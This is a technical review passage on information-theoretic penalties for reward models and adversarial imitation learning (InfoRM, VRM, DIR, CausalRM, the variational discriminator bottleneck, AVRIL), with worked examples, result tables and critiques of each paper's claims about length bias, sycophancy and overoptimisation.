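A similar penalty appeared earlier in work on control tasks, where the concern was bad labels rather than surplus text. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2024) trains a reward model on labels from annotators who are inconsistent with one another, and pulls the model's latent space strongly towards a fixed prior. A flexible model can fit two contradictory labels by finding some accidental difference between the two cases, and the strong pull towards the prior discourages the model from encoding such differences.

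Disagreement also lowers the value of real features. Suppose a feature takes 1 bit to store and people approve of a response exactly when it has the feature. The feature carries 1 bit about the label if annotators record every verdict correctly, 0.19 bits if they record the wrong verdict a quarter of the time, and only 0.03 bits if they do so 40% of the time. At a weight of 0.1 per stored bit, the feature is worth storing in the first two cases but not in the third.

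The calculation is the same if nobody makes a mistake and 40% of people have the opposite taste. A penalty on I(X;Z) can't distinguish a careless annotator from one who wants something different, and the stronger it is, the more it favours features on which nearly everyone agrees. That is probably fine for a robot learning to walk, but it is more worrying for questions on which people reasonably differ.

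Miao and colleagues ran a related test of their reward model, InfoRM, on language models. They deliberately mislabelled 25% of a synthetic preference dataset. Reinforcement learning stayed stable with InfoRM, while the standard reward model led to marked overoptimisation. Because the errors were random, the test covers careless labelling but not differences of taste.

### Separate latents for priorities and content

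*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the latent variables meanings in advance. Its Variational Reward Model is based on the idea that a judge first decides what matters for a prompt, such as safety if the request is dangerous, and then examines the response. One latent variable, v, is a list of weights on objectives and depends only on the prompt. It follows a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. The other, z, is a list of semantic features, such as coherence. It depends on both the prompt and the response, and is Gaussian as in InfoRM. The score is a learned function r(v,z).

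Training maximises an *evidence lower bound*, the usual objective for models with latent variables. For one comparison it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(v,z_w)-r(v,z_l)\big)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(v\mid s)\,\|\,p(v)\big) - D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid s,a_w)\,\|\,p_0\big) - D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid s,a_l)\,\|\,p_0\big)$$

The KL penalty on v limits how far the priorities for one prompt can depart from a default set. The other two penalties limit what the features can record about each response, exactly as in InfoRM.

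Without v, VRM's bound is InfoRM's objective with β = 1. At that weight, the KL penalty is at least as large as any gain from better prediction, so a reward model that scores all responses equally is already optimal. Variational autoencoders also use a weight of 1, but storing a lot of information in their latents helps them reconstruct their input. VRM only has to predict a preference, which contains at most 1 bit. Since the trained model is accurate, either the code gives the KL terms less weight than the formula does or training ends far from the optimum.

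An additional loss gives v its intended meaning. The training data, UltraFeedback, include separate scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Liu and colleagues standardise the preferred response's scores, convert them into weights that sum to one, and train v to match these weights. This target is questionable because it reflects what the winning response was good at, which may not be what the judge cared about. For example, a response can win because it is helpful and still get its highest score for honesty.

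With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone, VRM beat an ordinary reward model in every category of RewardBench:

| Test | Ordinary reward model | VRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.0% | 97.1% | 3.1 |
| Chat Hard | 93.0% | 94.2% | 1.2 |
| Safety | 76.7% | 85.4% | 8.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 89.7% | 3.1 |
| UltraFeedback-Cleaned | 89.0% | 92.4% | 3.4 |

The last row is a cleaned subset of the dataset that supplied the training data, so VRM improves on familiar data too, whereas InfoRM improved almost only on unfamiliar data. VRM's improvement is therefore less likely to come from discarding information. A score that can weigh features differently for different prompts may just fit the labels better. GPT-4 produced those labels, so the results measure how well VRM predicts another model's preferences, not people's.

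The ablations do not show whether the KL terms explain the gain, because Liu and colleagues did not remove them. They did remove the supervision of v, which made no noticeable difference to accuracy, so the extra scores do not explain the gain. They also did not include InfoRM among their baselines. Comparing their model with InfoRM, or with a version without the KL terms, would have been more informative than comparing it with the six preference-optimisation methods in their table, most of which did far worse than the ordinary reward model.

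They also used the reward model to train policies with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. For a Qwen2.5-7B policy, VRM raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.5% to 45.3% and the length-corrected win rate from 39.8% to 50.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the raw win rate rose from 44.8% to 48.1%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 55.3% to 52.0%. Longer answers would produce that combination, so VRM's penalties may not reliably remove a preference for length.

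The theory does not help much either. Liu and colleagues give an upper bound on the error rate for new comparisons. Its complexity term is roughly the square root of D/(2N), where N is the number of comparisons and D is the sum of their KL terms. They describe this term as small when the training set is large, but D grows in proportion to N, so more data do not make it small. If the KL terms average 2 nats per comparison, the bound on the error is above 100%.

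### What the KL terms cannot tell apart

In all these methods, only two properties of a feature affect training: how much it helps predict the label and how much information it takes to store. Some spurious features do badly on both counts. If longer responses win only because they tend to be more correct, a representation that already stores correctness gains nothing from also storing length, so even a light penalty removes length. The same goes for details that happen to separate winners from losers in a few training examples.

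Miao and colleagues rely on this when they say that detail in a response can be relevant to preference but length alone is not. If annotators favour length for its own sake, though, the labels do not support that distinction.

A penalty can make a reward model worse by removing the most important information before it removes information about length. Suppose half of all responses are long and 1% contain a dangerous error, independently of length. Annotators always reject a response with the error. Otherwise they approve 80% of long responses and 20% of short ones. The table gives the information in bits and the value of I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) for two values of β.

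| What Z stores | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and the error | 1.081 | 0.285 | 0.177 | 0.069 |
| Length only | 1 | 0.272 | 0.172 | 0.072 |
| The error only | 0.081 | 0.010 | 0.002 | −0.006 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the lighter weight, the best representation stores both features. At double that weight, the best representation discards the dangerous error and keeps the length. The error is decisive when it occurs, but mutual information is an average, and the error is too rare to add much to it. No choice of β in this example keeps the error and drops the length. Doing that requires specifying to the training procedure which feature is the length.

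## Can the penalty be aimed at a known bias, such as response length?

One can choose a single attribute, B, such as response length, and penalise only information about B. Li and colleagues do this with DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models), whereas Miao and colleagues compress everything with InfoRM.

### Two terms and their bounds

Li and colleagues use one symbol for both the annotator's choice and the model's prediction of it, but their objective makes sense only if the two are kept apart. With Y for the choice, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the last hidden state of the network, training maximises

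$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(\hat Y;B)$$

The first term has to involve the annotator's choice, because the predictions of a confidently wrong model also depend strongly on the input. Training can change the model's predictions but not how often annotators picked the longer response, so the penalty has to involve the predictions.

The Bradley-Terry loss again takes care of the first term. Bounding the penalty takes two steps. The network computes its score from Z, so by the data-processing inequality the prediction cannot contain more information about B than Z does. CLUB, the upper bound that works from samples, then limits what Z contains:

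$$I(\hat Y;B) \le I(Z;B) \le I_{CLUB}(Z;B)$$

A small two-layer classifier provides the forecast of B that CLUB requires. After each update of the classifier, the reward model takes a step that should lower both the preference loss and the CLUB estimate. Training takes about a third longer than for a standard reward model. (The published debiasing loss has a minus sign in front of the CLUB estimate, so anyone who followed the printed algorithm literally would increase the information about the bias. This is presumably a misprint, because the trained models do become less biased.)

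Li and colleagues found it too hard to predict an exact word count from Z, so for length they made B a yes-or-no label for whether the preferred response was longer. The classifier's input is the hidden state of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

### What a correlation coefficient misses

Several earlier methods penalise the Pearson correlation between reward and length, which only measures how well a straight line describes the relation. Suppose responses have 100, 200 or 300 words, equally often, and the reward model gives them rewards of 1, 0 and 1. The correlation is zero, so a correlation penalty does nothing. But length completely determines the reward, so their mutual information equals the reward's full entropy, 0.918 bits. A policy trained on this reward could get the maximum reward by padding every answer to 300 words.

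The yes-or-no label loses this advantage. In the example, the longer of two responses scores a point more if the lengths are 200 and 300, a point less if they are 100 and 200, and the same if they are 100 and 300. These cases are equally likely, so knowing which response is longer does not help predict which one scores higher, and the mutual information between the two is zero. A label with several length bands would detect the U-shape. Li and colleagues also measure their success on length with the Pearson coefficient, so their length experiments do not show that mutual information detects anything a correlation would miss.

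### Length, flattery and formatting

The length test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model trained on a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length was 0.533 for the standard reward model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods compared. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit on length accounts for 28% of the variation in reward for the standard model and 22% for DIR, a modest reduction for a penalty aimed at length. Oddly, the preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the standard model's bias toward length did not come simply from longer responses being preferred more often.

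They then used PPO to train policies on the reward models. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as percentages. The opponent on AlpacaEval was a GPT-4 model.

| Reward model | Average of nine capability benchmarks | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 62.8 | – | – |
| Skywork (standard, public) | 63.3 | 29.4 | 13.2 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 25.2 | 11.0 |
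| DIR | 66.2 | 31.3 | 19.7 |

DIR leads in every column, and on another test set its policy wrote 679 tokens per answer, compared with 754 for the baseline. The benchmark average overstates the improvement, though, because most of the gain comes from one trivia test, where the score rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Without that test, the gain over the starting model is 0.9 points. A weaker starting model improved more evenly, from 55.7% to 59.3%. On AlpacaEval, the length correction still removes more than a third of DIR's wins, so its policy still benefits from length.

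The same penalty can be added to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. On the weaker starting model, the penalty raised the benchmark average from 53.3% to 60.1% and shortened answers by about 7%.

The sycophancy experiment compares aimed compression (DIR) with general compression (InfoRM). Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into some of the training responses, in nine mixtures, and then tested each reward model on pairs in which the rejected response began with that phrase. Averaged over the mixtures, accuracy was 85.7% for the standard model, 88.3% for InfoRM and 90.0% for DIR. On unaltered pairs, InfoRM and DIR were nearly equal, at 87.7% and 87.9%. General compression therefore achieved more than half of DIR's improvement over the standard model without being given any information about the bias.

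The clearest success was with formatting. In about 2% of the training pairs, a bold or list-formatted response was falsely labelled as better than the plain one. The standard model then scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. With DIR these figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% is ideal. Accuracy on a filtered RewardBench rose in three of four categories, but fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the easiest.

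### When the longer answer really is better

People often prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, so a penalty on length may remove legitimate information. Suppose the longer response is better in 80% of pairs. A model that always identifies the better response will pick the longer one 80% of the time, so its predictions contain 0.278 bits of information about which response is longer. If the penalty forces this information to zero, the model has to pick the longer response exactly half the time. Its accuracy then cannot exceed 70%, because even if it correctly picks the shorter response in the 20% of pairs where that one is better, it must wrongly pick the shorter response in another 30%.

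DIR as implemented is less restrictive than this, because its label records whether the winner was the longer response. If the classifier cannot predict that label, the score gap between winner and loser has the same distribution whether the winner was longer or shorter. The model must then be equally accurate in both cases, but it may still score long responses higher overall if people prefer them more often. In the example, a model that always scores the better response higher by the same margin satisfies this condition with 100% accuracy. Li and colleagues make a similar general claim, that labels comparing the two responses remove a bias without distorting the reward, but they do not give this reason.

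Real reward models make mistakes, so making them equally accurate on hard and easy comparisons means losing some accuracy on the easy ones. When Li and colleagues raised β from 1 to 10, accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where superficial cues tend to mislead, rose from 47.9% to 64.4%. On the easy part, where such cues usually point to the right answer, it fell from 88.9% to 74.9%. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped markedly. They read this as overcorrection and recommend β = 1, but note that someone who cares most about hard cases might choose a larger weight. The right setting depends on how much of the preference for length is legitimate, which can't be determined from comparisons alone.

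The other difficulty is that someone has to know the bias and be able to label it. Length and bold type are easy to label. Sycophancy is harder, because the experiment used one fixed phrase, while real flattery comes in many wordings and often consists of agreeing with a false claim. Building a detector for that would be a substantial project, and the detector would make its own errors. To handle multiple biases, Li and colleagues add one penalty for each, and they tried length and sycophancy together. The combined model beat the standard one on both, but the penalties interfered with each other. In one mixture, accuracy on the flattering pairs was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% with the sycophancy penalty alone and 84.4% with both penalties.

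### Splitting off what does not depend on the prompt

Length is a property of the response alone. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, use this fact to find suspicious preferences without naming them in advance. Each pair of responses usually appears in the training data with only one prompt, so a reward model can fit the labels while ignoring the prompts. They found that a strong public reward model came close to doing this. When they replaced the original prompt with unrelated ones from the dataset, the gap between the rewards for the two responses stayed centred on its original value.

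They split the gap between two responses, Δr(s), into a *prompt-free* part g, which is the same for every prompt, and a *prompt-related* part, Δr(s) − g. Mutual information defines the split. Let V₁ and V₂ be preference labels drawn at random from the prompt-related and prompt-free gaps, W a label drawn from the full gap, and W̄ one drawn after averaging the model's choice probability over prompts. Mao and colleagues require

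$$I(V_1;\bar W) = 0, \qquad I(V_2;\bar W) = I(V_2;W)$$

The first condition keeps prompt-free preferences out of V₁, and the second keeps prompt-related ones out of V₂. Constant labels would satisfy both conditions trivially, so among the permitted splits they choose the one with the highest entropy H(V₁). The solution turns out to be the g for which

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma(\Delta r(s) - g)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

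where the average runs over prompts that could have led to these two responses. The left side falls steadily as g rises, so a binary search finds the answer and no second model is needed. For instance, if the gap is 3 under one prompt and 1 under another that is equally likely, then g = 2, and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1. Without the prompt, the remaining preference is a coin flip.

The training loss is still Bradley-Terry, with no information term. The split only determines the order of the training data. At each step the algorithm computes g for a batch of comparisons, with the preferred response first, and sorts them into two clusters. It trains on those with a small or negative g and puts the others back for later, up to a limited number of times. The reasoning is that a large positive g means the model already scores the winner higher regardless of the question, so further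 training on that pair would probably strengthen the bias. Mao and colleagues report that, compared with strong baselines, the reward model generalised better and the policies trained on it were better aligned.

The split handles the legitimacy problem sensibly. If extra detail is worth more in reply to an essay request than to a yes-or-no question, that difference stays in the prompt-related part. But some preferences that hold for every prompt are also legitimate, such as a dislike of insults, and the method holds back training on those too. It also misses the form of sycophancy in which a response agrees with whatever the user has just claimed, because that depends on the prompt. The split also needs responses that fit several prompts. If a pair makes sense for only one, the equation gives g = Δr(s), and the whole preference counts as prompt-free even if it is entirely about the question.

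### Separating causal from non-causal factors

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also object that nobody can list every bias in advance. Their model, CausalRM, maps the language model's embedding to two Gaussian latents. The first, Z_c, is meant to hold the causes of human preference and has 128 coordinates. The second, Z_n, is meant to hold everything else, such as length and style, and has 512. Only Z_c feeds the reward. Training minimises a weighted sum of these terms:

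| Term | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss, computed from Z_c | 1 | Z_c failing to predict the annotator's choice |
| KL from Z_c to a standard normal | 0.001 | Information about the embedding in Z_c |
| KL from Z_n to a standard normal | 0.001 | Information about the embedding in Z_n |
| Success of an adversary that predicts the choice from Z_n | 0.05 | Information about the choice in Z_n |
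| Error in reconstructing the embedding from both latents | 0.001 | Information lost from both |

The adversary is a small network that learns to predict the choice. A *gradient reversal layer* flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the rest of the model, so the rest of the model learns to make the adversary's predictions worse.

None of these terms penalises information about length in Z_c, the part that determines the reward. If annotators prefer longer responses, the adversary pushes information about length out of Z_n, while the preference loss and the reconstruction error are both lower when Z_c stores it. Only the KL term on Z_c discourages this, and its weight is a hundredth of InfoRM's.

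The experiments turned out better than this analysis suggests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred and 20% of the rejected training responses. At test time they added it to 30% of each. A model that normally ranks about 71% of pairs correctly, but always prefers the response with the phrase when only one has it, should score about 62% on this test. The standard model scored 59.2%, InfoRM 66.8% and CausalRM 70.6%.

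On mathematics problems, CausalRM's average reward varied least with the length of the solution. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods, neither of them DIR, in which length had been specified as the bias. CausalRM was also more sensitive to correctness. When Yang and colleagues replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged, CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model and 29% for InfoRM.

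Removing the adversary raised the variation with length to 0.13, so the adversary evidently helps. Its reversed signal may also reach the language model shared by both latents and weaken obvious cues there before the split. Removing both KL terms did far more damage, and accuracy on the inserted-phrase test fell to 46.0%, below chance.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the causes of preference can be separated from spurious features, and that recovering true causes from preference data alone is an open problem in general. They prove that Z_c can recover the causes if the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and if the distribution of Z_c is the same in all of them. But the training loss does not use environments or enforce the second condition. The proof also assumes that spurious features have no effect on the reward once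 the causes are known. If annotators like length for its own sake, length is a cause of their preference by this definition, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the method to remove it.

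## How is the penalty used when rewards are inferred from demonstrations?

A demonstration shows what an expert did but includes no comparison to serve as the label Y, so adversarial methods create their own label. They mix the expert's state-action pairs with pairs from the learner's attempts and train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to separate them. Y records whether a pair came from the expert or the learner. The policy earns more reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's, and the two networks train in alternation. Spurious features are a danger here too, because the discriminator can use any difference between expert and learner, even one unrelated to the task.

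The simplest version, *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), computes the reward directly from the discriminator's output. If training succeeds, expert and learner become indistinguishable and the output is 0.5 everywhere, which leaves a trained policy but no reward to reuse. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which solves this by building a reward into the discriminator.

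### A reward inside the discriminator

AIRL's discriminator has the form

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where s' is the next state, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, g is the learned reward and h is a *shaping term*. The policy maximises log D − log(1−D). This simplifies to f − log π(a|s), which is f plus an entropy bonus.

To see why g is a reward, consider what happens once the learner matches the expert. Then D is ½, so f = log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with deterministic transitions, an optimal policy also satisfies

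$$\log \pi_E(a\mid s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where r is the true reward and V(s) is the value of being in state s. The two expressions match if g is r and h is V, each up to a constant. Fu and colleagues prove that this is the only solution if the true reward depends on the state alone and the states are sufficiently connected.

Without h, the learned reward has to include any shaping term. Adding such a term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for any function Φ, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so its presence cannot be detected from demonstrations. But if the environment changes, a policy trained on the shaped reward can perform badly. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. With a state-only g, the average return over five runs was 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy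 trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL had learned before the legs were disabled scored −58.8 when transferred directly and did not move forwards.

### When the discriminator is too good

Adversarial training needs a discriminator that makes mistakes, because the generator can learn less from a more accurate one. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied networks that generate images by fooling a discriminator. If real and generated data occupy separate regions, there is a perfect discriminator whose gradient is zero at every data point. They prove that when a discriminator is within ε of this one, the gradient that reaches the generator is at most a constant times ε/(1−ε).

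An image generator learns by backpropagation through the discriminator, but a policy only receives a number for each step, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to imitation. A similar failure can still occur. Suppose the expert's position on a track is normally distributed around 10 and the learner's around 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best discriminator has log-odds of 10s − 50 in favour of the expert at position s. The probability D that it assigns to the expert is about 2 × 10⁻²² at position 0 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at position 1. GAIL-style training often uses −log(1−D) as the reward, which is effectively zero at both positions, so the policy gets no useful signal to move towards 10.

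AIRL's reward is the log-odds, which are −50 and −40 in this example, so the reward still has a slope. But this assumes an ideal discriminator. Any function that separates the two groups widely enough brings the classification loss close to zero, and a neural network's log-odds need not rise steadily in the gap between them. For AIRL, an erratic reward is probably a bigger risk than a flat one.

### A budget for the discriminator

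The *variational discriminator bottleneck* of Peng and colleagues handicaps the discriminator by limiting what it can store about its input. An encoder maps a state to a Gaussian distribution over Z, and a single linear unit followed by a sigmoid computes D from a random draw of z. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{expert}\big[\log D(z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{learner}\big[\log(1-D(z))\big] + \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(p(z\mid s)\,\|\,p_0)\big] - I_c\Big)$$

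The information penalty uses the KL upper bound on I(X;Z) from earlier, averaged over an equal mix of expert and learner states. β adjusts during training to keep this average near the budget I_c. The policy's reward is −log(1−D), with D evaluated at the mean of Z instead of a random draw.

To stay within the budget I_c, the encoder has to place expert and learner states close enough together, relative to the noise, that their distributions overlap. Peng and colleagues illustrate the effect with discriminators that separate two Gaussian clouds. Without a budget, the discriminator D jumps from 0 to 1 at a sharp boundary and is flat elsewhere. As I_c shrinks, the jump becomes a gradual slope, so D has a gradient toward the expert's region even at points deep in the learner's region.

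They argue that perfect classification needs 1 bit, so any budget below 1 rules it out. This is right if the budget is in bits, because with equal numbers of expert and learner states, Y has exactly 1 bit of entropy, and Z cannot contain more information about Y than about X. But the Gaussian KL formula uses natural logarithms, so the budget is in nats and the threshold is 0.693. A budget of 0.8 would therefore not guarantee that perfect classification is impossible, even though it is below 1. Their usual choice of 0.5 nats is 0.72 bits, which is comfortably below the threshold.

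By Fano's inequality, which converts leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate, a discriminator with this budget can be at most about 95% accurate. The limit falls to about 90% if the encoder places all expert states at one mean and all learner states at the opposite one. When Peng and colleagues trained a simulated character to dance, their discriminator's accuracy settled near 80%, while GAIL's discriminator became almost perfect. However, the budget is an average, so the discriminator may classify some states with near certainty if it stores little about others.

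These ceilings apply to noisy draws of Z. The policy's reward is determined by the noise-free means, where the discriminator can still classify every state correctly, but with limited confidence. In the example with two opposite means, D is at most 0.97 for the expert and at least 0.03 for the learner.

A theorem in the paper's appendix shows that the gradient moves the encoding of each generated sample towards the encodings of real data and away from those of other generated samples. The weights on these pulls and pushes depend on the encoder's density, and the theorem gives a positive lower bound on this density that does not vanish as I_c approaches zero. The theorem assumes an optimal discriminator, the same noise variance for every input, and a KL below I_c for each input, whereas training limits only the average KL.

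At I_c = 0 the encoder gives every input the same mean, so changing a sample doesn't move its encoding, and the gradient is exactly zero even though the density is positive. Peng and colleagues' conclusion that the gradient does not vanish therefore doesn't follow. Some budget between zero and 1 bit may well work best, but the theorem can't be used to find it. Like the result it extends, the theorem concerns backpropagation through the discriminator, so it applies to imitation only by analogy.

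### Imitating motion from a single demonstration

In the main experiments, a simulated humanoid learned to copy motion-capture clips of human actors, with one clip per skill. The error is the average difference between the humanoid's joint angles and those in the clip, in radians, over three random seeds. All the adversarial methods in the table use the same basic discriminator architecture. *Instance noise* adds random noise to the discriminator's input. The *gradient penalty* penalizes the squared slope of the discriminator's output at expert samples, which makes the output change more gradually.

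| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 1.31 ± 0.16 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 1.07 ± 0.03 |
| GAIL, instance noise | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.95 ± 0.14 |
| GAIL, noise in last hidden layer | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 1.14 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.09 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.32 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
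| Bottleneck | 0.36 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.21 | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.05 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 ± 0.17 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck at least halved GAIL's error on every skill except running, where a gradient penalty alone did equally well. On the backflip, the bottleneck beat instance noise by less than the spread between seeds. Its advantage was large on the other three skills. Adding a gradient penalty to the bottleneck further reduced the error on four of the five skills.

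Noise alone helps less because the network can enlarge its internal representation until the noise is negligible. The KL term prevents this by penalizing large means. The bound's sensitivity to the scale of Z is therefore useful here, though it is a nuisance when measuring information.

The discriminator's architecture also made a large difference. An earlier adversarial method with a simpler discriminator had an average error of 1.55 across the five skills. GAIL with the new discriminator, whose weights change with the phase of the motion, reduced this to 0.83, and adding the bottleneck reduced it further to 0.33.

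Peng and colleagues then replaced the motion data with 64 × 64 pixel video of a two-legged character running. The policy trained with the bottleneck learned to run, but those trained with GAIL or a reward based on pixel differences did not. The bottleneck discriminator was most sensitive to coherent patches around the character, while GAIL's sensitivity was more scattered. This is consistent with the idea that a penalty removes irrelevant details. But the videos were renderings of a simulated character, so they had few of the differences in lighting or background that would make real footage a hard test.

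Whether a discriminator always needs a regulariser is less clear. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a large study that searched widely over training settings, achieved excellent sample efficiency with no explicit regulariser. An earlier comparison, which used a single set of settings, had found a gradient penalty necessary on those tasks. A regulariser can look essential partly because the unregularised baseline is poorly tuned. Copying acrobatics from one clip may be a harder problem, but the table does not show how the methods would rank if each were thoroughly tuned.

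### Moving a learned reward to another maze

VAIRL puts the bottleneck into AIRL. Separate encoders feed g and h, and the KL limit applies to both. To test whether the resulting reward transfers, Peng and colleagues learned a reward in one maze, flipped the maze left to right, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The C-maze, from Fu and colleagues' experiments, has one internal wall, and the larger S-maze has two. The table shows the average true return over five runs in the flipped maze (higher is better).

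| Method | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −24.6 ± 7.2 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| VAIRL with β = 0 | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL, gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

On the C-maze, a gradient penalty without a bottleneck worked as well as the best version of VAIRL. On the S-maze, AIRL learned nothing useful with or without the gradient penalty, while VAIRL with the gradient penalty matched the expert.

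It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the information penalty. Setting β = 0, which keeps the noisy encoder but removes the KL term, gives a score of 62.3 on the S-maze against VAIRL's 74.0, a gap far smaller than the spread between runs. Most of the improvement over AIRL on that maze therefore came with the noisy encoder. The KL term does help on the C-maze, but the encoder without it did worse there than plain AIRL, so the term may only have offset harm that the encoder caused. The table has no result for β = 0 with a gradient penalty, so one can't tell whether the information penalty contributed to the best score.

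VAIRL has less theoretical support than the imitation version. AIRL's discriminator contains π(a|s), which enters D directly without passing through Z. Even if Z contains no information and f is constant, D can separate the expert's data from the learner's whenever the expert takes actions that are improbable under the learner's policy. A budget below 1 bit therefore does not rule out perfect classification in VAIRL. And if the budget prevents f from reaching log π_E, the proof that g recovers the true reward no longer applies.

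Both mazes also have only two inputs, the horizontal and vertical position, and each matters for reaching the goal, so the penalty had no irrelevant feature to remove. Peng and colleagues observed a smoother reward that rose more steadily towards the goal. This is valuable for retraining a policy, but it is a different benefit from ignoring spurious features.

### A distribution over the reward

Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers may prefer to learn a distribution over rewards instead of a single function. Older Bayesian methods had to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate reward, often thousands of times. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) avoids this with *Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning* (AVRIL). AVRIL also learns entirely from recorded data, which suits its intended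 use in medicine, where researchers cannot test a half-trained policy on patients.

AVRIL trains two networks together. One gives each state-action pair a Gaussian distribution q(R|s,a) over its hidden reward R. The other estimates Q(s,a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. For each recorded step, training maximises the sum of these terms:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| log of e^{κQ(s,a)} / Σ_b e^{κQ(s,b)} | Make the expert's action likely; κ is how reliably the expert picks the best action |
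| −D_KL(q(R∣s,a) ‖ p₀(R)) | Keep the reward's distribution near a standard normal prior p₀ |
| λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s',a')∣s,a) | Make the two networks agree |

The expression Q(s,a) − γQ(s',a') is the reward that the Q-values imply for one step. The first term on its own is ordinary imitation by classification, and its Q-values can be any scores that rank the expert's action highest. The third term makes the Q-values consistent with a reward. But every set of Q-values implies some reward, so without the KL term, q could match whatever reward the policy network implied.

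The second term is an information penalty if every state-action pair has the same prior and the KL is averaged over the distribution of pairs in the data. The mean KL is then an upper bound on I((S,A);R), the information that a reward drawn from q carries about the state-action pair, for the same reason as in the bound on I(X;Z).

The argument fails if the prior differs between pairs, for example by favouring some states in advance. It also fails if the prior correlates the rewards of similar states, because the KL between whole reward functions is then not a sum over pairs. That KL, averaged over many possible datasets, instead bounds the information between the dataset and the reward function. Chan and van der Schaar start from a prior over whole functions and arrive at the sum over pairs as an approximation.

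The approximation makes the variance of AVRIL's q an unreliable measure of how much evidence supports the reward in states the expert visited. A Bayesian posterior narrows as data accumulate because the prior counts only once. In AVRIL's practical objective, the KL appears once per recorded step, so copying every demonstration ten times multiplies the whole objective by ten and leaves the best q unchanged. The variance can still indicate which states the expert never visited, and in a small grid world it was highest there.

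Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on intensive-care records, where the task was to predict whether clinicians put a patient on a ventilator and, in a second version, also whether they gave antibiotics. They report that AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods compared in both versions. The learned reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which is medically sensible. In three simulated control tasks with one to fifteen demonstrations, AVRIL reached the expert's level but sometimes needed more data than specialised imitation methods. None of these tests isolates the effect of the KL term. The medical results measure agreement with past decisions, so relying on a feature that influenced clinicians for bad reasons would improve the score.

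### Squared-reward penalties

Chan and van der Schaar point out that their KL term contains a simpler penalty. For a Gaussian q with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the part that depends on the mean is μ²/2. When the two networks agree, μ is the implied reward, so the term penalises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)^2$$

If σ is fixed at 1, the information penalty reduces to a squared-reward penalty. Half the mean squared reward is then an upper bound on I((S,A);R), where R is the reward plus standard normal noise. If the reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the bound is 0.5 nats and the true mutual information is about 0.34 nats.

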